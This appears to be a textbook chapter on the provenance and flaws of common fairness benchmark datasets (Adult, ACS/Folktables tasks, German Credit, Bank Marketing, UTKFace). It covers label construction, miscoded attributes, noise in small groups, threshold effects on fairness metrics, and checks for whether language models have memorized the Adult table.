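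Respondents chose their own sex and race from fixed lists, so these labels are probably more reliable than the race labels in COMPAS, which officials recorded. White people make up 85.5% of the file, Black people 9.6%, and Asians and Pacific Islanders, who share one category, 3.1%. The "American Indian or Eskimo" and "Other" categories have fewer than 500 people each, too few to estimate error rates precisely.

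Barry Becker of the computer company Silicon Graphics extracted the file. In 1996, he and his colleague Ronny Kohavi donated it to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public archive, as a general test for classifiers. According to the repository's *Adult* (1996) page, Becker kept people over 16 with an adjusted gross income above $100, a survey weight above 1 and at least one working hour a week. That left 48,842 rows with 14 features and the label. Calders and colleagues used the dataset in a 2009 fairness paper, partly because it contained sensitive attributes.

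The repository names the source only as the "1994 Census database", which could refer to several products. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) identified the March 1994 survey as the source and rebuilt the data from it. They compared Adult's columns one at a time with more than 400 survey variables, and accepted a variable only if every row in Adult still had an exact counterpart in the survey. Thirteen of the 15 columns, counting the label, matched exactly. Native country matched for most rows, and the weight column did not match. After they applied Becker's filters as closely as possible, the reconstruction had 49,531 rows, 689 more than Adult. Unlike Adult, it also contains each income in dollars.

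### The income column and the missing wives

Two thirds of the people in Adult are men, although women were nearly half of the American workforce in 1994. The likely cause is the filter on adjusted gross income, which is roughly a taxpayer's income from taxable sources minus items such as retirement contributions. According to the data archive IPUMS CPS, the Census Bureau calculated this figure with a model that simulates tax returns, rather than asking for it in interviews.

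A married couple usually files one tax return. According to the IPUMS CPS entry for the variable, *UH_AGI_A1*, the value comes from the head of the tax filing unit. In a 2008 email that Daniel Feenberg published, a Census Bureau employee wrote that only one spouse in a married couple has tax values. If that was also true in 1994, the other spouse, usually the wife, failed the $100 condition and was left out of the file.

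Adjusted gross income also appears to be the source of the label. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's page for a related dataset, *Census-Income (KDD)*, that dataset's label is based on total personal income, while Adult's is based on adjusted gross income. If a husband earned $30,000 and his wife $25,000, their joint income would be $55,000, so Adult would have one row, for a man above the threshold, and none for the woman. If they were unmarried, it would have two rows, both below the threshold.

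Joint tax returns therefore probably account for some of the 19.8-point difference in base rates between men and women in Adult. This is inferred from the documentation, some of which describes later years, but joint returns would also explain why women are underrepresented in the dataset. Ding and colleagues, like most papers, call the label individual income. Until someone separates the spouses' earnings, a gap between the sexes on Adult is poor evidence about women's pay.

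The related dataset, often called KDD Census, avoids the problem because it uses each person's own income. Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*, list 299,285 rows from 1994 and 1995, of which 284,556 remain after cleaning. About 6% of the labels are positive, so a model that predicts a low income for everyone is right about 94% of the time.

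### Weights, capital gains and missing values

The column fnlwgt ("final weight") is a survey weight, not a characteristic of the person. The Census Bureau gives each respondent a weight for calculating national totals because some groups are more likely than others to end up in a survey sample. According to the original documentation, copied in Hugging Face's *Adult Census Income Dataset*, the Bureau adjusts the weights to match independent population estimates. The weights in Adult add up to 9.3 billion, more than the world's population, so they are presumably in hundredths of a person. That gives a plausible total of 93 million Americans.

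*Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026), a textbook, finds a correlation of only −0.01 between the weight and the label, and advises against using the weight as a feature. Weighting barely changes the overall share of people above the threshold in the training file, from 24.1% to 23.9%, but claims about the American population should still be based on weighted figures.

The two columns for capital gains and losses came from the Census Bureau's tax model, although Fabris and colleagues describe Adult's attributes as self-reported. O'Hara explains in *Tax Variable Imputation in the Current Population Survey* that from 1979 to 2002 the model randomly assigned average amounts from tax statistics. In Adult, about 8% of people have a capital gain and 5% a capital loss. Adjusted gross income includes capital gains, so a person to whom the model assigned a large gain could end up above $50,000 because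 of it. A classifier that uses the column then gains accuracy by detecting the random assignment. Dropping both columns is an easy way to check whether a result depends on them.

The Bureau also caps extreme values to protect respondents' identities, a practice called top-coding. Capital gains in Adult stop at $99,999. *Welfare Effects of Labor Income Tax Changes on Married Couples* (2021) describes how, until 1995, the survey also replaced incomes above a maximum with that maximum. This should not affect Adult's label, which depends only on whether income exceeds $50,000. The label can still be wrong because the Bureau filled in missing answers and because people tend to under-report their income in household surveys.

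Question marks stand for missing values, which occur in the columns for occupation (2,809 rows), type of employer (2,799) and native country (857). Papers report two different sizes for Adult because some drop all incomplete rows, which leaves 45,222. A comma and a space separate the values in the file, so software can read the question mark as one more category unless the user sets it to skip the space and treat the question mark as missing.

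### A label that no decision depends on

Fabris and colleagues call the prediction task contrived. A lender or landlord who cares about income asks for proof of it, and a tax office already has the figure. An advertiser might want to guess who is rich, but nobody built Adult for that purpose, and the dataset doesn't record who saw an advertisement or what they gained from it.

A gap between groups in Adult is hard to interpret because no decision depends on the prediction. In lending, a false negative is a person who would have repaid but did not get the loan. In Adult, it is a person with a high income whom a model classified as having a low one, and the mistake does not affect them. Equal opportunity assumes that people with Y = 1 deserve a good outcome, but the predictions in Adult don't lead to any outcome. Demographic parity could make sense if the prediction determined who got a job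 or a salary, but here it only makes the predictions less accurate.

As with COMPAS, a researcher can still show that an algorithm works as designed. But the researcher can't determine from the data how much accuracy is worth giving up for a smaller gap between groups, because neither the accuracy nor the gap has a consequence.

### What happens when the threshold moves

There is no practical reason for Adult's income threshold to be $50,000. Ding and colleagues report a median income of $26,000 and place $50,000 at the 76th percentile overall, the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. These percentiles match the share of high incomes in Adult, so they probably describe the dataset's filtered population rather than all Americans.

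Because so few women and Black people are above the threshold, a model can be accurate for them without learning much. Ding and colleagues trained a logistic regression that was right for 85% of people overall, 92.7% of women and 91.4% of Black people. Predicting a low income for everyone would be right for about 89% of women and 88% of Black people. (Fabris and colleagues give 93% for Black people, which does not fit the 88% figure.) Higher accuracy for women on Adult may therefore reflect only how few of them are above the threshold.

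To see how results depend on the threshold, take two groups of 100 people with these incomes:

| Income | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $25,000 | 40 | 60 |
| $25,001 to $50,000 | 35 | 30 |
| Over $50,000 | 25 | 10 |

Suppose that a classifier predicts every label correctly, and that a fairness method then achieves demographic parity by changing positive predictions in group A to negative ones. The results for the same 200 people are:

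| | Threshold $25,000 | Threshold $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Base rates in A and B | 60% and 40% | 25% and 10% |
| Demographic parity gap before | 20 points | 15 points |
| Predictions changed | 20 | 15 |
| Accuracy after | 90% | 92.5% |
| True positive rate in A after | 40/60 = 67% | 10/25 = 40% |
| Equal opportunity gap after | 33 points | 60 points |
| Accuracy of predicting "low" for everyone | 50% | 82.5% |

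At the $50,000 threshold, the initial gap is smaller than at $25,000 and removing it reduces accuracy less, but the method worsens equal opportunity more. Measured as a ratio, however, the initial gap is larger at $50,000, where group A has 2.5 times as many positives as group B, compared with 1.5 times at $25,000.

Ding and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on their reconstruction, moving the income threshold from $6,000 to about $70,000. At each threshold, they trained gradient boosted decision trees as a baseline and applied three fairness methods, one that edits the data, one that works during training (in-processing) and one that adjusts the predictions. The in-processing method, by Agarwal and colleagues, retrains the classifier on reweighted data until it approximately meets a fairness constraint.

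Reaching demographic parity or equal opportunity reduced accuracy much more at income thresholds near $25,000 than near $50,000, so Adult's usual $50,000 threshold makes the loss look small. When an in-processing method enforced demographic parity, the equal opportunity gap grew steadily as the threshold rose. At high thresholds, few positives remained, so the confidence intervals for the equal opportunity gap were wide and the methods were hard to compare.

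The experiment is better evidence about the task than about which method is best. Ding and colleagues tuned the data-editing method only at $50,000 and used default settings for the in-processing method, so either might do better at other thresholds with more tuning. But the plain baseline's accuracy and gaps also varied substantially with the threshold, and the tuning of the fairness methods can't explain that variation.

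The last row of the example points to a risk on Adult itself, where a method can appear fair by finding almost no high earners and lose at most 9 points of accuracy. The logistic regression is 85% accurate, while a model that predicts a low income for everyone is 76% accurate and has no demographic parity, equal opportunity or equalized odds gap. Reporting the true positive rate of each group shows when this happens.

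### Five tasks from the American Community Survey

Ding and colleagues also created replacement tasks from the American Community Survey, which the Census Bureau sends to about 3.5 million households a year. Unlike the CPS, it is mandatory. Their Python package, Folktables, downloads the public records and applies a filter and a labeling rule for each task. These are the tasks for the whole US in 2018, with the accuracy of always predicting the more common label and of gradient boosted trees:

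| Task | Who is included | Y = 1 | Rows | Constant | Trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | Over 16, working at least 1 hour a week, income above $100 | Income above $50,000 | 1,664,500 | 63.1% | 79.7% |
| ACSEmployment | Over 16 and under 90 | Employed and at work | 3,236,107 | 56.7% | 78.5% |
| ACSPublicCoverage | Under 65, income below $30,000 | Has public health insurance | 1,138,289 | 70.2% | 78.5% |
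| ACSMobility | Over 18 and under 35 | Same address a year ago | 620,937 | 73.6% | 75.7% |
| ACSTravelTime | Over 16, employed and at work | Commute over 20 minutes | 1,466,648 | 56.3% | 65.0% |

The filters make some tasks harder or more specific. More than 90% of Americans live at the same address as a year earlier, so ACSMobility includes only young adults, who move more often. ACSPublicCoverage leaves out people over 65 because Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans, covers most of them. The 20-minute commuting threshold is the national median.

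Some of the labels are easy to misread. In ACSMobility, despite its name, 1 means that the person did not move, so the equal opportunity gap compares groups among people who stayed. In ACSEmployment, soldiers get a 0, as do people who have a job but were away from it, for example on parental leave, which could affect a comparison between women and men. In ACSTravelTime, people who work at home get a 0 because they have no commuting time. "Worked at home" is also a value of the feature for means of transportation, so a model can classify these people perfectly without learning anything about commuting.

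ACSMobility is a weak test for another reason. A logistic regression reached 73.7% accuracy on it, compared with 73.6% for always predicting the same outcome. A model that gives nearly everyone the same prediction has almost no gap between groups to reduce.

### Which faults of Adult the new tasks fix

Fairlearn's documentation presents ACSIncome as an improved alternative to Adult, with about 34 times as many rows and data from 2018 instead of 1994. The change in how income is measured may matter more. ACSIncome uses each person's own total income, so a working wife has her own row and label. About 37% of people in ACSIncome have incomes above $50,000, compared with 24% in Adult, and researchers can choose another threshold. The tasks also cover 50 states and Puerto Rico in each of five years, so Ding and colleagues could compare results across places and years. They found more variation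 between states than between years.

The race column is also more detailed. It separates Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders from Asians and adds a category for people of two or more races. However, none of the five tasks has a column for Hispanic origin, so researchers who want to compare Hispanic people with others have to add it from the original survey.

More data did not remove the disparity in errors. In the 1994 reconstruction, the true positive rate was 58.0% for white people and 46.5% for Black people, a gap of 11.5 points. On ACSIncome in 2018, the rates were 66.5% and 51.7%, a gap of 14.8 points. Ding and colleagues attribute the disparity to persistent social inequality and to the fact that such features cannot predict income perfectly. The larger gap in 2018 does not show that the disparity grew, because $50,000 was a much less exceptional income by then and the income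 measure probably changed as well.

All five tasks still use only American data, as Ding and colleagues acknowledge. The labels still come from survey answers, and the Census Bureau filled in missing values and capped extreme ones. Most of the tasks still aren't tied to a decision. ACSPublicCoverage comes closest, since an agency might want to find poor people who lack insurance. But the label records who has insurance, not who is eligible, so someone without coverage may not have applied or may not qualify. Ding and colleagues recommend their datasets for comparing methods and warn against basing substantive claims about inequality on them alone.

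"Retiring Adult" also conjectures that no method for demographic parity or equal error rates, including in-processing, beats a well-tuned tree model with a separate threshold for each group, because such trees are already close to the best possible accuracy. If this is right, an in-processing method tested on census data should at least match that simple adjustment. However, the adjustment requires knowing each person's group at the time of the decision, while many in-processing methods do not.

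### Language models that may have seen the table

Researchers also test language models on these tables by writing each row as text and asking for the label. Adult has been public since 1996, so its test rows and their labels may be in a model's training data. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) reviewed five papers on such models and found that none had checked for this. One of the models in those papers, TabLLM, was tested on Adult and German Credit. The review cites Bordt and colleagues (2024), who found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had memorized many popular tables word for word and that language models did better on tables from their training data.

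The evidence of memorization is weaker for Adult. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues, 2025) applied Bordt's tests to six models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS and versions of Alibaba's Qwen. None of the models completed any of 250 rows from Adult, whereas one Qwen model completed 182 of 250 from Iris, a small table of flower measurements. In *Limited Reference, Reliable Generation* (2025), another Qwen model recognized Adult, described its use for predicting income and listed column names with a few errors. The paper classes this as general familiarity rather than strict memorization.

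Silvestri and colleagues argue that a model can benefit from having seen a table even if it cannot recite it. In one test, they hid 20% of a row's values and asked the model to choose the true ones from five options. In a second, the model had to pick the real row from a set that included four altered copies. They counted a dataset as contaminated if a model did significantly better than random guessing, and found contamination in four of eight tables. They write that their results contradict the claim that models have not memorized Adult.

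A language model could beat random guessing on Adult without ever having seen the file, because some columns reveal others. For example, "husband" in one column suggests the person's sex, and two columns record education in different forms. Silvestri and colleagues treat beating random guessing as the minimum for suspecting that a model has seen the data, and give more weight to a model that also beats guesses based on how common each value is. So far, the tests show that some language models have learned what Adult is, but not that they have memorized the label of a particular person in it.

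If a model had memorized test labels, both its measured accuracy and its fairness results would be wrong. Suppose it has memorized the correct labels for a share m of the test rows in each group and predicts the rest normally. Its measured true positive rate is then m + (1 − m) × TPR, where TPR is its rate without memorization, so the equal opportunity gap is multiplied by 1 − m. With a quarter of the labels memorized, a real gap of 12 points would appear as 9. The false positive rate gap shrinks in the same proportion, while the demographic parity gap moves toward the difference in base rates.

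Renaming the columns and replacing the categories with codes makes a table harder for a language model to recognize, but it also removes meaning that the model can legitimately use, so a drop in accuracy is hard to interpret. A cleaner test is to build ACSIncome from a survey year whose data the Census Bureau published after the model's training cutoff. The training data may still describe the task and the columns, but it cannot contain those rows.

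## German Credit and Bank Marketing: miscoded attributes and small groups

German Credit contains real loans, so unlike Adult it records decisions that mattered to the people in it. Its main weaknesses are that nobody can tell from the file which borrowers were women, and that it has only 1,000 rows. Bank Marketing has more than 40 times as many rows, but the usual comparison also depends on a small group.

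### A thousand loans from the 1970s

According to Fabris and colleagues, a regional bank in southern Germany, most likely Hypo Bank, granted the loans in the German Credit dataset between 1973 and 1975. Walter Häußler, who worked there, used them in a doctoral thesis on automated credit decisions. The data reached the UCI archive in 1994. Each row has 20 features about a borrower's finances, credit history and personal situation. The label is 1 ("good") if the borrower paid every installment on time. The "bad" label covers everything from a late payment to default, so some borrowers labeled bad may have repaid in full.

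German Credit includes only people whom a bank clerk had approved, so it has the selective labels problem described for COMPAS. A model trained on it could at most serve as a second check on approved applicants. The data contain no evidence about the people the bank turned away or whether the clerks treated groups equally.

Bad loans make up 30% of the German Credit file, but the original sources report a rate of only about 5%, as Szepannek and Lübke (2021) note in *Facing the Challenges of Developing Fair Risk Scoring Models*. Whoever drew the sample deliberately oversampled bad loans to balance the classes. This multiplies the odds of a bad loan by (0.30/0.70)/(0.05/0.95), or about 8.1. If a model trained on the file predicts a 50% chance that a loan is bad, the real chance at the bank was about 11%.

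Oversampling also exaggerates differences between groups. Le Quy and colleagues report that 42.1% of borrowers aged 25 or under were labelled bad, compared with 27.2% of older ones. If selection into the file depended only on the label, dividing the odds of a bad label by 8.1 gives rates of 8.2% and 4.4% among the bank's actual loans. The gap is then 3.8 points at the bank, compared with 14.9 in the file.

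True and false positive rates are the same in the file and at the bank, because each is calculated from people with a single label, but the demographic parity gap changes. A classifier with a true positive rate of 0.85 and a false positive rate of 0.5 in both age groups would have a gap of 5.2 points in the file and 1.3 points at the bank. A demographic parity gap measured on German Credit is therefore not an estimate of how unequally a bank would approve loans.

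The choice of threshold also affects the gaps. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994) page requires a cost matrix in which accepting a bad customer costs 5 and refusing a good one costs 1. With those costs, a lender should refuse anyone whose chance of being a bad borrower exceeds 1/6. But if the costs apply to the bank's real mix of loans, the equivalent threshold in the oversampled file is 0.62. The page doesn't specify which mix the costs apply to. Han and colleagues report plain accuracy, which weights both mistakes equally.

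### Grömping's corrections

In 2019 the statistician Ulrike Grömping published a report on errors in the file's documentation, along with a corrected version of the file called South German Credit. Szepannek and Lübke count 11 features, out of 20, that needed correction. For six of them (checking account, credit history, savings, property, housing and foreign worker), the documentation attached the wrong descriptions to the codes. Four others look like ordinary numbers but are codes for ranges. The eleventh combines sex and marital status.

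The old documentation reverses the foreign-worker code. It lists 96.3% of the borrowers as foreign workers, but the correct figure is 3.7%, or 37 people. A researcher who uses this column as S with the old descriptions gets the right size for the gap but names the wrong group as disadvantaged. Even with the correct code, a test set with 30% of the rows would have only about 11 foreign workers.

Some of the other errors led to strange findings. Le Quy and colleagues observed that 88.3% of people with no checking account were good borrowers. Under the corrected codes, these people had at least 200 marks in their account or a regular salary paid into it. About half of the people who actually had no account were bad borrowers. Borrowers described in the old documentation as having a "critical account" had repaid all their loans from this bank. In the column for dependants, 1 means three or more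 people and 2 means two or fewer.

The loan amounts are not the actual values either. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019) page explains that they were transformed with an unknown formula that preserved their order, and that the original amounts are unknown.

The wrong descriptions don't affect most classifiers' predictions, because those models use only the codes. They do affect anyone who explains a model's decisions, as well as tests of language models that read each row as text, since the old documentation describes a person with money in the bank as having no account. Researchers should use the corrected version, which has a 2020 update cited in the R documentation for *South German Credit Data*.

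### The missing sex column

Correcting the descriptions doesn't restore the borrowers' sex. These are the four codes that occur in the combined column, with the "sex" that researchers usually derive from them:

| Code | People | Old documentation | Corrected meaning | Derived "sex" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A91 | 50 | Divorced or separated men | Divorced or separated men | Male |
| A92 | 310 | Divorced, separated or married women | Single men, and women who are or have been married | Female |
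| A93 | 548 | Single men | Married or widowed men | Male |
| A94 | 92 | Married or widowed men | Single women | Male |

Only 92 people in the file are certainly women, all of them single, and the derived column counts them as men. The "female" group mixes men and women in unknown proportions, so the total number of women could be anywhere from 92 to 402. It is also unclear how widows were coded, because the code table does not list them in any female category.

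The effect on a measured gap depends on the share q of women among the 310 people with code A92. Women make up 92/690, or 13%, of the "male" group. If a model's approval rate depends only on a person's real sex and differs by d between women and men, the measured gap is

|q − 0.13| × d

If q is one half, a real gap of 10 points would be measured as 3.7 points. If q were below 13%, the measured gap would have the wrong sign. Real approval rates probably also depend on marital status and age, which differ between the two groups, so the column could show a gap even if women and men in the same circumstances are treated alike.

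A fairness method trained on this column can also benefit single men but not single women, if it closes the gap by approving more applicants from the "female" group.

Researchers kept using the column after Grömping's report. Fabris et al. list eight papers from 2020 and 2021 that use sex as the sensitive attribute on German Credit, including papers by Baharlouei et al., Martinez et al. and Perrone et al. Le Quy et al. split the combined column into sex and marital status and reported that 35.2% of women and 27.7% of men were bad borrowers. The 2023 benchmark by Han et al. has a "gender" attribute with groups in a ratio of 1 to 2.23, which matches a split of 310 to 690.

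Szepannek and Lübke dropped the column and simulated a gender instead. They assigned people to "male" or "female" according to their checking account, then randomly switched up to half of the men, which weakened gender's relation to the other features by an amount they could control. They found that removing unfairness reduced accuracy only slightly unless that relation was strong. Such a simulation is a legitimate test of an algorithm, but its results concern an invented attribute and don't describe German women in the 1970s.

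### How much of the gap is noise

Even a correct sex column would leave the problem of size. Suppose that a researcher holds out 30% of the rows for testing, and that the groups have the same sizes as in the derived column. The test set then has about 93 people in one group and 207 in the other. If the model predicts "good" for a share p of about 0.7 in each, the standard error of the demographic parity gap is

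√(p(1 − p)(1/93 + 1/207)) = √(0.21 × 0.0156) ≈ 0.057

or 5.7 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval would extend about 11 points in each direction.

Han and colleagues report a gap of 7.36 ± 4.35 points for their plain baseline (mean and standard deviation over ten random splits). The gap on each split is an absolute difference, so the average is above zero even when a model treats both groups the same. With no real gap and a standard error of 5.7 points, the average would be about 4.6 points and the standard deviation 3.4, so the reported gap is not much larger than chance alone would produce.

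Averaging over more splits doesn't solve the problem, because every split draws on the same 1,000 people. Even a test that used each person once would leave the gap with a standard error of 3.1 points. For a 5-point gap to be twice its standard error, the test set would need about 1,600 people.

The measures that use the label are even noisier because they compare fewer people. In the test set above, the equal opportunity gap would compare about 60 good borrowers with 150, and the difference in false positive rates would compare 33 bad borrowers with 57. The accuracy and F1 score of Han and colleagues' baseline imply a true positive rate of about 0.86 and a false positive rate of about 0.49. At those rates, noise alone would produce an average difference of 4 points in true positive rates and 9 points in false positive rates.

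Han and colleagues report an equal opportunity gap of 2.7 points, which is less than one would expect from noise alone, and an equalized odds gap of 14.5 points. If the second figure is the sum of the differences in true and false positive rates, as their results for other datasets suggest, noise would account for about 13 points of it. There may therefore be no real gap on this column for a method to reduce.

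Han and colleagues collected accuracy results on German Credit from three earlier papers, which reported about 69%, 69% and 78%. Two of these are below the 70% achieved by predicting "good" for everyone. With 300 test rows, the standard error of an accuracy near 75% is 2.5 points, so small differences between methods mean little.

Age is a better sensitive attribute for this dataset. The file records it directly, and the 14.9-point difference in base rates between younger and older borrowers is about four times its standard error. But only 190 people are 25 or under. A test set with 30% of the rows would have about 57 of them, and the demographic parity gap would have a standard error of 6.7 points. Han and colleagues report 12.2 ± 6.0 for age and don't recommend German Credit for either attribute.

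Cross-validation makes better use of the dataset by testing each person once, on a model trained without that person's data. This lowers the standard error for age to about 3.7 points, not counting variation from training. That may be precise enough to detect a large gap in the baseline, but hardly enough to rank several methods that all reduce it. Formal tests for small subgroups help in judging such results, but they don't make up for the small sample.

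### Bank Marketing: who benefits from a phone call?

The Bank Marketing data comes from a Portuguese bank's phone calls to clients between 2008 and 2013. The bank was selling term deposits, which are savings accounts that lock up money for a fixed period, and the label is whether the client subscribed. Le Quy and colleagues describe a version with 45,211 rows, and Han and colleagues use one with 41,188.

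About 12% of clients subscribed, so predicting "no" for everyone is right about 88% of the time. Han and colleagues' baseline reached 91.2%. The data also include the length of the last call, which isn't known before the call is made, so a realistic test should leave that column out.

Bank Marketing has no column for sex or race, so researchers usually use age, and sometimes marital status, as the sensitive attribute. Han and colleagues' overview of datasets incorrectly lists gender and race for Bank Marketing and calls the task "credit", but they report results for age and describe the task correctly elsewhere. The smaller of their two age groups has roughly 1,070 people, about one for every 38 in the larger group.

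With 30% held out, the test set has about 320 people from the small group and 12,040 from the large one. Han and colleagues report a demographic parity gap of 10.9 points, and the lower of the two selection rates is 44% of the higher. Together these figures imply rates of about 20% and 9%. The standard error is then

√(0.20 × 0.80/320 + 0.09 × 0.91/12,040) ≈ 0.023

or 2.3 points. The second term contributes about 1% of the variance. Doubling the number of people in the large group would therefore make almost no difference, and the size of the whole dataset is a poor guide to its precision.

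The gap had a standard deviation of 4.3 points across Han and colleagues' runs, so differences in training must have added to the sampling noise. The equal opportunity gap, 6.2 ± 4.9 points, is less certain. Even if a quarter of the small group subscribed, its true positive rate would be calculated from only 80 people. Han and colleagues do not recommend this dataset either.

A gap between groups is harder to interpret, because either kind of error harms the client far less than a refused loan would. If a model wrongly predicts that a client will not subscribe, the bank doesn't call and loses a sale, and the client misses an offer that might still be available at a branch. If it wrongly predicts a subscription, the client gets an unwanted call and the bank wastes an employee's time.

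It isn't clear which group a gap puts at a disadvantage. The baseline's accuracy and F1 score imply that it selects only about 8% of clients overall, so the 20% rate must belong to the small age group. The model favors that group if a call is a benefit, and enforcing demographic parity may then take calls away from it. But the group bears more of the burden if calls are a nuisance or expose people to sales pressure.

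Equal opportunity makes somewhat more sense here, since it requires that interested clients of different ages be equally likely to hear about the deposit. If the concern is unwanted calls, false positive rates are the better comparison. A paper that uses Bank Marketing as more than a numerical exercise should state which concern it addresses.

### Credit Card Default and Communities and Crime

Fabris and colleagues counted uses of two other tables from the UCI archive, 11 for Credit Card Default and 26 for Communities and Crime. Credit Card Default covers 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan in 2005, about 22% of whom defaulted on a payment. Le Quy and colleagues list sex, marriage and education as its sensitive attributes.

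For testing lending methods, this table has a clear advantage over German Credit because it is larger. Holding out 30% gives 9,000 people. Even if only a third of them were in the smaller group, the standard error of the difference between two group rates near 22% would be about 0.9 percentage points. But these clients already had a card, so the data again exclude rejected applicants. As in COMPAS, the label is 1 for the bad outcome, so mistakes about reliable clients affect the false positive rates and not the equal opportunity gap.

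In Communities and Crime, each of the 1,994 rows describes an American community, not a person. The label is the violent crime rate, and the sensitive attribute is based on the Black share of the population. Both are continuous, so researchers who want a classification task with two groups must choose a cutoff for each. Each choice changes the base rates, much as moving the income threshold does in the census data.

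Each community counts equally in this table's error rates, whatever its population. Equal false positive rates would mean that a model wrongly labels low-crime communities as high-crime equally often, whether or not many Black people live there. Black and white residents could still differ in how likely they are to live in a wrongly labeled community, because most communities contain both groups and communities vary in size. Comparing residents would require weighting each community's error by the number of people from each group who live there.

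## UTKFace and CelebA: attributes judged from a face

Photographs from the internet rarely come with the age, sex or race of the person shown, so whoever builds a face dataset has to add them. For UTKFace, a program estimated these attributes and a person checked the estimates. For CelebA, a labeling company supplied 40 attributes per photograph, including whether the face was attractive. Most labels in the two datasets are therefore impressions, whereas the errors in Adult and German Credit concern facts that somebody once knew. For most of these labels, a model's error rate measures how often it disagrees with an impression of the person's face.

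### Where the UTKFace labels came from

UTKFace comes from AICIP, a research lab at the University of Tennessee, and has more than 20,000 photographs of people aged 0 to 116. Fairness papers usually cite *Age Progression/Regression by Conditional Adversarial Autoencoder* (Zhang, Song and Qi, 2017) as the source. That paper presents a network that makes a face look older or younger, and describes a smaller set of images. Zhang and colleagues took about 3,000 photographs from two collections, Morph and CACD. Because these had few babies or very old people, they downloaded 7,670 more from Bing and Google with search terms such as "baby" and "15 years old". For the downloaded faces, they took age and gender from the caption or an age estimator. The combined 10,670 images were spread evenly over gender and age.

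The public release is more than twice as large and much less even. Shkabrii and colleagues count 23,705 images, of which 32.2% show people aged 25 or under, 44.1% people aged 26 to 45, and 23.7% older people. The difference affects fairness tests because, if men and women had the same spread of ages, their base rates would match at every age cut-off and a perfect classifier would have no demographic parity gap.

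Each UTKFace file name contains the age in years, a gender code (male or female) and one of five race codes. According to AICIP's project page, an algorithm called DEX estimated all three attributes and a human annotator double-checked them. DEX (Deep EXpectation) is an age estimator. It finds the face and combines the predictions of 20 networks trained on photographs of celebrities, according to ETH Zurich's *IMDB-WIKI* page. It is designed to estimate apparent age, which Rothe, Timofte and Van Gool (2016), in *Deep expectation of real and apparent age from a single image*, define as the age other people perceive.

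The celebrity photographs have labels for age and gender but not for race, so it is unclear how DEX could have estimated race. Annotators may have assigned it without an estimate from DEX. AICIP does not report how many annotators there were or how often they changed an estimate. A person can easily spot a toddler labeled as 40 but can hardly tell 28 from 31, so the check probably removed large age errors and left small ones near a cut-off.

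UTKFace labels race as White, Black, Asian, Indian or Others, which covers groups such as Hispanic, Latino and Middle Eastern people. The US census counts people of Indian descent as Asian and lets Hispanic people choose any race. A gap between white and Asian people on UTKFace therefore involves different groups from a white-Asian gap on Adult, which uses Census Bureau data.

### Perceived and self-reported groups

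Labels based on appearance are right for some questions, such as whether a camera system fails more often on faces that look Black. But a claim about how a model treats Black people, or women, concerns people who describe themselves that way, and annotators will place some of them in another group. People of mixed ancestry and transgender people are probably the most likely to be misplaced, and the model's errors on them then count toward the other group's average.

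The size of the effect depends on why the annotator was wrong. Suppose that a model predicts Y = 1 for 60% of faces that look male and 40% of faces that look female, and that 5% of men look female to the annotator and 5% of women look male. The model then predicts Y = 1 for 0.95 × 60 + 0.05 × 40 = 59% of men and for 41% of women. The demographic parity gap is 20 points between the recorded groups but 18 between the groups as people describe themselves. In general, the second gap is

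(1 − a − b) × the gap between recorded groups

where a and b are the shares of each group whose appearance the annotator misreads. Careless mistakes have the opposite effect. If an annotator sometimes presses the wrong key, the recorded groups mix people whom the model treats differently, and the measured gap is smaller than the real one.

### One set of faces, several benchmarks

"UTKFace" in a results table can refer to different tasks. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Sakata and Fukuchi, 2026) uses it with two age classes, while Shkabrii and colleagues (2026) use it with three. The Fair Fairness Benchmark by Han and colleagues has another version.

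| | Label | Sensitive attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Sakata and Fukuchi | Age 30 or over | Gender |
| Shkabrii and colleagues | Age 25 or under, 26 to 45, over 45 | Race: White, Black, Other |
| Han and colleagues | Two age classes | Gender, or race in two groups |

In the last version, the two age classes contain 46.5% and 53.5% of the faces. Given the age distribution above, the cut-off must lie between 26 and 45. The two race groups contain 42.6% and 57.4%, which matches a split between white people and everyone else. A race gap in that benchmark is therefore a difference between white people and a combined group of Black, Asian, Indian and other people, whereas Shkabrii and colleagues keep Black people separate and merge the rest.

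To see what the cut-off does, take 100 women and 100 men with these ages:

| Age | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Under 18 | 18 | 17 |
| 18 to 25 | 22 | 8 |
| 26 to 29 | 16 | 12 |
| 30 to 45 | 26 | 34 |
| Over 45 | 18 | 29 |

The split between women and men is invented, but the combined age distribution is close to that of UTKFace. A classifier that gets every age right has these demographic parity gaps:

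| Y = 1 means | Base rate, women | Base rate, men | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 or over | 82% | 83% | 1 point |
| 26 or over | 60% | 75% | 15 points |
| 30 or over | 44% | 63% | 19 points |
| Over 45 | 18% | 29% | 11 points |

With three classes, Shkabrii and colleagues take the largest difference over all classes and pairs of groups. Here the differences are 15 points for the youngest class, 4 for the middle one and 11 for the oldest, so the reported gap would be 15. The same faces and perfect predictions can therefore produce gaps from 1 to 19 points.

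As with the income threshold in Adult, the cut-off also affects how much accuracy a fairness method must give up. To remove the gap by changing predictions for men, a method has to misclassify 19 men at a cut-off of 30 but only one at 18.

The only fairness measure Sakata and Fukuchi report is demographic parity, which is hard to defend as a goal for this task. The difference in base rates reflects which photographs the collectors happened to find, and a model that judges age correctly will reproduce it. Social scientists sometimes use such models to estimate the make-up of a population from photographs. They need the predicted share in each group to match the real share, whether or not the groups are alike.

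Error rates make more sense if the model is meant for checking ages. With a cut-off at 18, a false negative is an adult whom the system mistakes for a child and turns away, and a false positive is a child it lets through. The equal opportunity gap compares how often the system wrongly turns away women and men. None of the three tasks in the comparison can test this, because their cut-offs are all above 18.

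### Errors shared by the training and test labels

Age estimators may be less accurate for some groups than for others. *Fair and Accurate Age Prediction Using Distribution Aware Data Curation and Augmentation* describes equally accurate age prediction across ethnicities as an open research problem. If DEX had such a bias and the annotator did not catch it, the UTKFace labels now contain that bias, and no test on UTKFace can detect it.

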